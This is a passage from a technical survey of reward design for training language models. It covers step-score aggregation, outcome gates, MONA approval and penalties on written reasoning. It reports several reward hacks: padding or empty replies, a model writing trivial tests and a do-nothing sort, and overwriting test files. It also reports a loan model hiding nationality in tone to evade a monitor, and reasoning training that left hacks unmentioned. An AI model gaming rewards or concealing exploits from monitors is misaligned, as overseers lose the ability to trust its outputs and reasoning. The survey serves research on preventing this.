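The design also doesn't ensure that the language model gives the same state the same score twice. Suppose each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the software asks for a new score whenever it needs one. In a 40-step episode, it scores the first state once and each of the 39 intermediate states twice. The total error then has a standard deviation of about 0.9, nearly as much as a success is worth. These errors average out over many episodes, so the best policy doesn't change,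 but learning may suffer badly. In one of Wang's runs, random potentials that the model couldn't influence limited success to 23.4%, less than half the usual rate. While the subgoal stays the same, storing each score for the next step removes nearly all of this noise and halves the number of calls.

The paper doesn't show how such scores affect learning. Hounwanou and colleagues switched shaping off in their only training experiment, on a small version of the DoorKey puzzle, because calling a 14-billion-parameter model at every step would have taken weeks on their hardware. Agents given only the subgoals succeeded in 9.3% of episodes, compared with 28.1% for ordinary PPO, with three short runs each. The program that checks for completed subgoals never recognised the planner's wording, so the agents stayed on their first subgoal throughout.

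### A bonus for good reasoning

In February 2026, Zhang, Li and colleagues, in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, presented a reward for the quality of a model's reasoning. They trained a reward model on 103,000 pairs of correct solutions, which DeepSeek-V3.2 had compared for organisation, relevance, repetition and errors. If $r_v$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the quality score scaled to between 0 and 1, the reward is

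$$r = r_v\,(1 - \alpha + \alpha q) .$$

With $\alpha = 0.2$, a correct answer receives a reward between 0.8 and 1, and a wrong answer receives 0. The table shows average accuracy on five science and general benchmarks and five mathematical ones.

| Model | General: correctness only | General: with quality score | Maths: correctness only | Maths: with quality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.3% | 19.4% | 32.5% | 35.7% |
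| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.9% | 31.1% | 44.0% | 46.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 27.9% | 31.8% | 20.4% | 24.2% |

Zhang and colleagues also state a theorem that this reward preserves the set of optimal policies, treating the quality score as a potential. But they set the potential to zero at the start and don't return it to zero at the end, so the shaping rewards add up to the score of the finished response. The original theorem requires a potential of zero at the end, which would make the shaping rewards add up to zero. Their potential also isn't a function of the state, because it depends on whether the final answer will be correct, which the text written so far doesn't determine.

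The bonus is therefore a new terminal reward. The training results also suggest this, because GRPO gives each response a single advantage, and true shaping would have cancelled out of it. The improvements of 2 to 4 points may well be real, but they come from the new reward.

How far this reward can change the best policy depends on what the policy controls. A reasoning model writes the whole answer, and each possible answer is either right or wrong. If the model could learn to give any answer with certainty, its best policy would give a correct one, and the quality score would only decide between correct answers. Every best policy under the new reward would then also be best under the old one, but not the reverse, because correct but rambling answers would no longer be optimal.

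A prompting policy doesn't have that control, because the worker samples its replies. Suppose that one prompt always leads to a correct answer with a quality score of 0.1, and another leads to a correct answer 90% of the time with a score of 0.9. The expected reward is $0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.82$ for the first prompt and $0.9 \times (0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.9) \approx 0.88$ for the second, so training pushes the policy toward the less accurate prompt.

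The loss has a limit, because every correct answer earns at least $1-\alpha$. If $A(\pi)$ is the accuracy of a policy, $\pi^*$ the most accurate policy and $\hat\pi$ the best one under the new reward, then

$$A(\hat\pi) \ge J_r(\hat\pi) \ge J_r(\pi^*) \ge (1-\alpha)\,A(\pi^*) .$$

With $\alpha = 0.2$, the best policy under the new reward keeps at least 80% of the highest possible accuracy. This guarantee doesn't limit how strongly a single update favours quality, because when every answer in a group is correct, dividing by the standard deviation cancels $\alpha$, just as it cancelled the weight in Wang's failed groups.

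### The missing test on prompting policies

None of these experiments trained a policy to steer a frozen worker. The shaped agents in *TIPS* come closest, because they choose what to look up over several turns, but they also write the answers themselves. The other results come from robot arms, a text game and models that solve problems directly. Yi and Song did train a controller that steers a frozen model, but they didn't use shaping.

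The algebra of potential-based shaping applies unchanged to a prompting policy, but the size of any speed-up may differ. A 4-point gain for a 7-billion-parameter search agent is weak evidence of how much shaping would help a controller with a few thousand parameters and seven or eight operations to choose from.

The Stanford code-repair experiment would suit a direct test because its controllers already learned with a critic. Developers could replace the eight bonuses with a potential based on the number of failing tests. If the controllers still stopped finishing their episodes, the form of the bonuses couldn't fully explain the original collapse. If they finished but solved no more than the 0.736 achieved with the sparse reward, the number of failing tests may be a poor measure of progress.

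## Learned step scores, outcome gates and approval of steps

A count of failing tests is a crude measure of progress, and a tutor or a research agent has no such count. Developers can instead train a process reward model, a language model that reads an attempt so far and scores its latest step. Its training data usually label each step as right or wrong. Human annotators supplied these labels for PRM800K, a dataset of mathematical solutions. Other projects estimate the labels by having a model finish the solution repeatedly from each step and counting the successes.

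Process reward models are good at choosing between finished answers. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained one on PRM800K and used it to pick the best of 1,024 answers to each problem in the MATH benchmark. Its picks were right 62.6% of the time, compared with 57.4% for the most common answer and 42.4% for a single attempt. Training a policy on the same scores is riskier, because the policy can change its steps to suit the reward model.

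### Why adding up step scores rewards length

Suppose a process reward model gives each operation of the `median` controller a score between 0 and 1. The table compares three ways of combining the scores.

| Episode | Sum | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean repair: 5 steps at 0.9 | 4.5 | 0.90 | 0.9 |
| The same repair with 10 needless inspections at 0.8 | 12.5 | 0.83 | 0.8 |
| 14 steps at 0.9 and one at 0.1 that ruins the patch | 12.7 | 0.85 | 0.1 |

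Every step with a positive score raises the sum, so a controller trained on the sum does best by adding correct but needless steps until it reaches the step limit. The sum also ranks the ruined patch first. The average removes the reward for padding, but the ruined patch still ranks above the padded repair because its fourteen good steps outweigh the bad one. Only the minimum ranks the ruined patch last.

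Cheng and colleagues' method, PURE, trains on the minimum. If $r_1, \dots, r_n$ are the step scores and $w$ is the worst step, the credit for step $t$ is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w. \end{cases}$$

Steps before the worst one share the blame because they led up to it, and steps after it can't change the minimum. In practice the software multiplies each score by a weight and then adds up the results as usual:

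$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i .$$

The lower the temperature $T$, the more of the weight falls on the worst step.

Cheng and colleagues illustrate the difference with a nine-step attempt at a maths problem. The first three steps plan a solution and the other six carry it out, with mistakes. In this example, scores can be negative and $T$ is 1.

| Step | Score | Credit from the plain sum | Credit from the weighted scores |
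|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plan) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 (plan) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 (plan) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

With the plain sum, the update makes planning more likely and calculating less likely, even though the attempt failed. With the weighted scores, it makes every step less likely, with the largest reduction at step 5, the first mistake.

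At $T = 1$, a step that scores 0.9 has a fifth of the weight of one that scores −0.7, so a long run of good steps can dilute a mistake. At $T = 0.1$, the value used in training, the higher-scoring step has about a ten-millionth of the weight of the other.

### What happened in training

When Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the plain sum, it collapsed after about 25 updates. By update 80, it averaged about 30% on five maths benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training. The researchers describe models that learned to plan without solving the problem. For example, one response to a trigonometry problem listed seven steps of useful identities but never put in the numbers.

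Training on the minimum was stable for at least 200 updates. The next table gives average accuracy on the five benchmarks. The model in the last column also received a reward for correct final answers on about 800 of the 8,000 training problems.

| Model | Untrained | Answer checks only | Step scores only | Step scores and some answer checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
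| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

The clearest benefit was that models trained with step scores needed only about 30% as many updates to reach the same accuracy on one benchmark, though each update also required running the 7-billion-parameter scorer. The combined method's 53.3% average is less impressive than it looks because it depends on AMC23, a set of 40 problems on which that method scored 82.5% and the others 60.0% each. Without AMC23, the combined method's version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B averages 46.0%, and the other two trained versions average 45.3% and 45.4%.

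Each figure also comes from the best version saved during a run, which leaves out any later decline. Such a decline occurred with step scores alone, when the share of correct answers fell sharply at update 270 while the step scores kept rising. The model had begun to reply "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The scorer's input is only the text up to the current step, so it detects no mistake in "Thank you" and can't take into account that no solution will follow. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run that used step scores alone.

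Taking the minimum of the step scores may itself encourage very short answers. If the scorer gives low scores to 5% of steps at random, a ten-step solution has about a 60% chance of receiving no low scores, while a one-step reply has a 95% chance.

Another exploit came from the baseline. In one version, the software subtracted an average score for each step, so a response with more steps lost more than a response with the same total and fewer steps. Blank lines marked the ends of steps, so the model stopped leaving them and wrote its whole solution as a single step. Direct rewards for brevity can fail in a similar way. *Walk Before You Run! Concise LLM Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model that received extra reward for shorter reasoning and learned to leave its reasoning empty and guess the answer.

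Cheng and colleagues don't report the simple padding that summed step scores reward, possibly because their runs with summed scores collapsed so early. The closest case was a run with doubled step scores and some answer checks. The model began repeating itself at length in responses with correct final answers, and training collapsed within five updates. Removing the correctness reward from these responses hardly helped, because the model switched to near-synonyms that the repetition detector missed.

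A step scorer for a prompting policy would have the same weaknesses. `inspect` is almost always a sensible operation, so a controller could collect good scores for inspecting and never submit. The Stanford code-repair controllers stopped finishing their episodes in much the same way.

### Paying for good steps only after success

PURE adds its answer checks to the step scores, so a failed attempt with good-looking steps still receives some reward. An outcome gate grants the step score only if the final result is correct.

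Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, tested such a gate on programming problems. They previously called the method Posterior-GRPO. The policy writes out its reasoning and then a program, and a learned scorer rates the quality of the reasoning as a whole with a score $q$ between 0 and 1. To create training data for the scorer, they had a larger model write reasoning for a problem, then an improved version and a version with planted flaws. They then trained the scorer to prefer the better version in each pair.

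Let $f$ be 1 if the response has the right format and $c$ be 1 if the program passes every test. The gated reward is

$$R = f + c + c\,q .$$

Without the gate, the reward would be $f + c + q$. A broken program whose reasoning gets a perfect score would then earn 2, the same as a working program whose reasoning scores zero. With the gate, the broken program earns 1 and the working one earns at least 2.

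The ablation compared these two rewards over 500 updates. Without the gate, the average quality score rose to nearly 1 within 50 updates, while performance on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, stagnated. With the gate, the quality score rose slowly and stayed moderate, and performance kept improving. A softer gate, which multiplied $q$ by the share of tests passed, did better than no gate but worse than the strict gate. Under the soft gate, a program that fails one test in ten still receives 90% of its quality score.

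The next table compares the gated reward with ordinary GRPO, which rewarded only format and correctness.

| Model | Test | Untrained | GRPO | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Average of nine coding scores | 50.4% | 54.9% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | LiveCodeBench | 30.7% | 32.5% | 36.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average of three maths benchmarks | 24.5% | 48.0% | 51.5% |

All three gains are between 3 and 4 points, so chance is a less likely explanation than it would be for a single gain. But the individual benchmarks are small. On LiveCodeBench, for example, the gated version of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved 46 of 166 problems and the GRPO version solved 39.

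### What the gate leaves in place

If we ignore the format term and assume that quality $q$ doesn't vary with success, a policy that succeeds with probability $p$ has an expected gated reward of $p(1+q)$. If the policy learns to make its reasoning look better, raising $q$ from 0.2 to 1, its expected reward rises by 0.8 on any problem without the gate, but by only $0.8p$ with it, or 0.08 on a problem it solves one time in ten. The gate therefore greatly reduces the gain from better-looking reasoning on problems the policy usually fails, but barely reduces it on problems the policy usually solves.

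If every attempt in a group is correct, the quality score alone decides the advantages. Fan and colleagues count this as a benefit, because plain GRPO learns nothing from such a group. But their scorer preferred the sounder reasoning in only 62.6% of 219 human-checked test pairs, where chance is 50%. DeepSeek-V3, a far larger model, got 66.9%. Dividing by the standard deviation would again magnify even tiny differences in score.

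An outcome gate also leaves any flaw in how the step scores are combined among successes. If the gated reward is the sum of several step scores, the padded repair still gets a higher reward than the clean one. Using the minimum step score instead of the sum would avoid this.

A prompting policy may also give up accuracy for quality, as it could with Zhang and colleagues' bonus for good reasoning. The gated reward has the same form but gives quality more weight, so its best policy is guaranteed only half of the highest possible accuracy, compared with 80% under their bonus. Giving $q$ a smaller weight would raise the guaranteed share.

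A faulty outcome scorer opens the gate for the wrong episodes. If the worker overwrites the test file, $c$ is 1 and the episode also receives its quality score. Fan and colleagues give a milder example from their GRPO baseline, which wrote a program for recognising perfect squares that ignored negative numbers. The program passed the benchmark's basic tests but failed the extended ones. If training had used only the basic tests, the gate would have opened.

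The gate also withholds step rewards from good reasoning when the final program fails. While building their test pairs, Fan and colleagues found sound reasoning whose program failed only because of an error such as a missing import. Under the gate, that attempt gets the same reward as a hopeless one, so a group of attempts that all fail still provides no training signal. Partial credit on hard tasks was one of the main reasons to want step rewards, and a strict gate removes it.

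Some of that credit can come from a source that is harder to exploit than a learned scorer. One reward that Fan and colleagues tried gives 1 for passing all tests, −0.3 for failing some, −0.6 for a crash and −1 for code that doesn't compile. After 400 updates, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved 40 of the 166 LiveCodeBench problems with this reward, 42 with the gated one and 45 with both. These results are too close to rank the three options. *BoT-GRPO* (2026) applies the idea to individual lines of web code, using penalties from a compiler, a code checker and a judge model.

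A gate is also safer when the score it controls is a measurement. *Afterburner* (2025) rewards code for running efficiently and sets that reward to zero if the code fails its tests. EDUARDO's tutoring reward instead used a judge model's verdicts as the gates and the student's measured gain as the amount.

### Step feedback that helped agents

The experiments described above trained models that solve problems directly. Two 2025 studies tested step-level feedback on agents that act over many steps, which is closer to what a controller does.

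*When Agents Go Astray*, by Gandhi and colleagues, describes SWE-PRM, which reviews a coding agent's recent steps while it works and gives it written feedback on problems such as loops, redundant exploration or a failure to stop. With a strong proprietary model as the reviewer, the agent resolved 50.6% of issues on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults, up from 40.0%. The reviewer is in effect an untrained advisor, and the agent's weights don't change, so training never rewards the agent for pleasing the reviewer. The result is good evidence that comments on steps can help a frozen agent, but it doesn't test whether the same comments would still be useful as a training reward.

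*Process vs. Outcome Reward* used step scores to train an agent that searches for documents and then answers questions. The agent learned from 5,000 questions and did better across five benchmarks than Search-R1, an agent rewarded for its final answers on about 90,000 questions. The method scores each step by simulating how the search might continue, and it gives needlessly long routes lower scores to discourage padding. It also trains on preferences between recorded steps, while Search-R1 uses online reinforcement learning, so the saving in data can't all be credited to the step rewards.

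### Approval without credit for later rewards

Even accurate-looking step scores can go wrong when training adds them to later rewards, because an early step can then earn credit for making a later scorer easier to fool. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove that credit. Their name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. An overseer, which can be a person, a model or a written rule, judges how useful each action is likely to be for the rest of the task. The agent then learns to choose the action that maximises

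$$r_t + a_t ,$$

where $r_t$ is the immediate reward and $a_t$ the overseer's approval. Rewards from later steps don't count, which is the same as setting $\gamma$ to 0. Any planning ahead has to come from the overseer's forecast.

This also removes the incentive to delay. Suppose the `median` code works, and the overseer's approval is 0.9 for `submit` and 0.6 for another `test`. A controller that adds up its rewards gets 1.5 by testing first and then submitting. Under MONA, it compares 0.6 with 0.9 and submits.

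Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, gave MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning the same step rewards in each of their language-model experiments. In one, Gemini 1.5 Flash read a programming problem, wrote ten tests for it, then wrote a program that had to pass them. A judge model scored whether the tests were correct but not whether they covered the problem.

With ordinary training, the model learned to write easy tests. For a sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. It earned a higher training reward than the MONA model but did much worse on separate, thorough tests. The MONA model wrote varied tests and a program that sorted the list. The reward for its tests depended only on the judge's score, so it gained nothing by making the next step easier. The pattern held across ten runs of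 each method.

In the other language experiment, the model summarised a loan application and then decided on the loan from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A model that didn't use nationality could earn an average reward of at most 0.4.

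The ordinary model exceeded 0.4 and almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to signal nationality through tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, its performance fell sharply. The MONA model reached roughly 0.4, and the swap did not change its performance.

### What approval costs and where it fails

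MONA earned less training reward than the ordinary model in both language experiments, but the ordinary model earned the extra reward through exploits. Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA to perform worse where the outcome reward is accurate, because an agent trained with it can't learn a good strategy if the overseer doesn't foresee its value. Their example is AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, a move that at first looked like a blunder. They didn't measure this loss in performance, and they advise against using MONA on current systems, where they consider better monitoring sufficient.

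An experiment in a small grid world shows how much MONA depends on the overseer's approval. An agent had to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it saw the box go in. By blocking the camera with one box, an agent could push in both and collect twice the reward. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to do this, and MONA agents with accurate approval didn't. But a short-sighted agent couldn't solve the task without approval, and noisy approval made the agent less reliable. In theory, if the approval equals the future reward that an expert would get after the action, the MONA agent does at least as well as the expert.

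Approval also has to be based on a forecast of a step's results rather than on the results themselves. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers replaced the overseer's judgement with the result of a frozen model's loan decision. The exploit came back, because the summaries' tone influenced the frozen model too. Scores computed by finishing an episode many times and counting successes would have the same fault, since they credit a step for any later exploit it makes possible. Many of the step scores that make credit assignment more accurate are computed this way.

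MONA doesn't prevent an exploit that fits in a single step. In the programming experiment, the model could still have copied the expected outputs of its own tests into the program. MONA therefore changes nothing for a prompter that writes one prompt per episode. It could help a controller or an advisor that acts several times, such as one that has the worker first write tests and later pass them. But an advisor could still learn to write advice that merely sounds useful to the overseer, because $a_t$ can be exploited like any other reward.

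### Penalties on written reasoning

Process reward models and monitors often read a model's reasoning, and scoring that reasoning during training can make it less informative. Google estimated this effect from a small training run that wasn't part of any production model.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes these measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the scorer, mentions of hacking stayed about constant, which suggests that scoring the reasoning caused the drop in mentions in the first run.

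The number of hacks that the model openly discussed probably fell by much less than 61%. If the features of the solutions track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start, of which the model mentioned 89, there were 126 at the end, of which it mentioned 80. By this rough estimate, openly discussed hacks fell by only a tenth. Silent ones quadrupled, from 11 to 46, though a developer who watched only the vocabulary would have seen a large improvement.

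Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes accidental cases at Anthropic similar to Google's (CoT, or chain of thought, is a model's written reasoning). It warns that later models could inherit the affected models' habit if their training starts from reasoning those models wrote.

Removing the penalty for mentioning a subject doesn't guarantee that a model will mention it either. In one loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, so the monitor rewarded mentions of nationality. The model still conveyed nationality through tone instead of mentioning it, probably because it tended to avoid the subject before training.

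Rewarding good reasoning can push a model to hide its exploits, just as penalizing bad reasoning can. Under Fan and colleagues' gate, a program that passes by exploiting the tests gets a higher reward if the reasoning behind it reads like an honest solution. They didn't look for this effect, and their tests may have left few exploits to hide. But a developer who adds such a reward can no longer treat tidy reasoning as evidence of honest work.

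A prompting policy's prompts and private reasoning need different treatment. The worker needs instructions from the prompt, so as long as an exploit depends on those instructions, penalizing suspicious ones can make it vaguer but can't remove it from the text entirely. The policy can, however, drop any mention of the exploit from its private reasoning and keep using it. Developers who want to monitor that reasoning should keep it out of every training score and base penalties on the worker's recorded actions instead.
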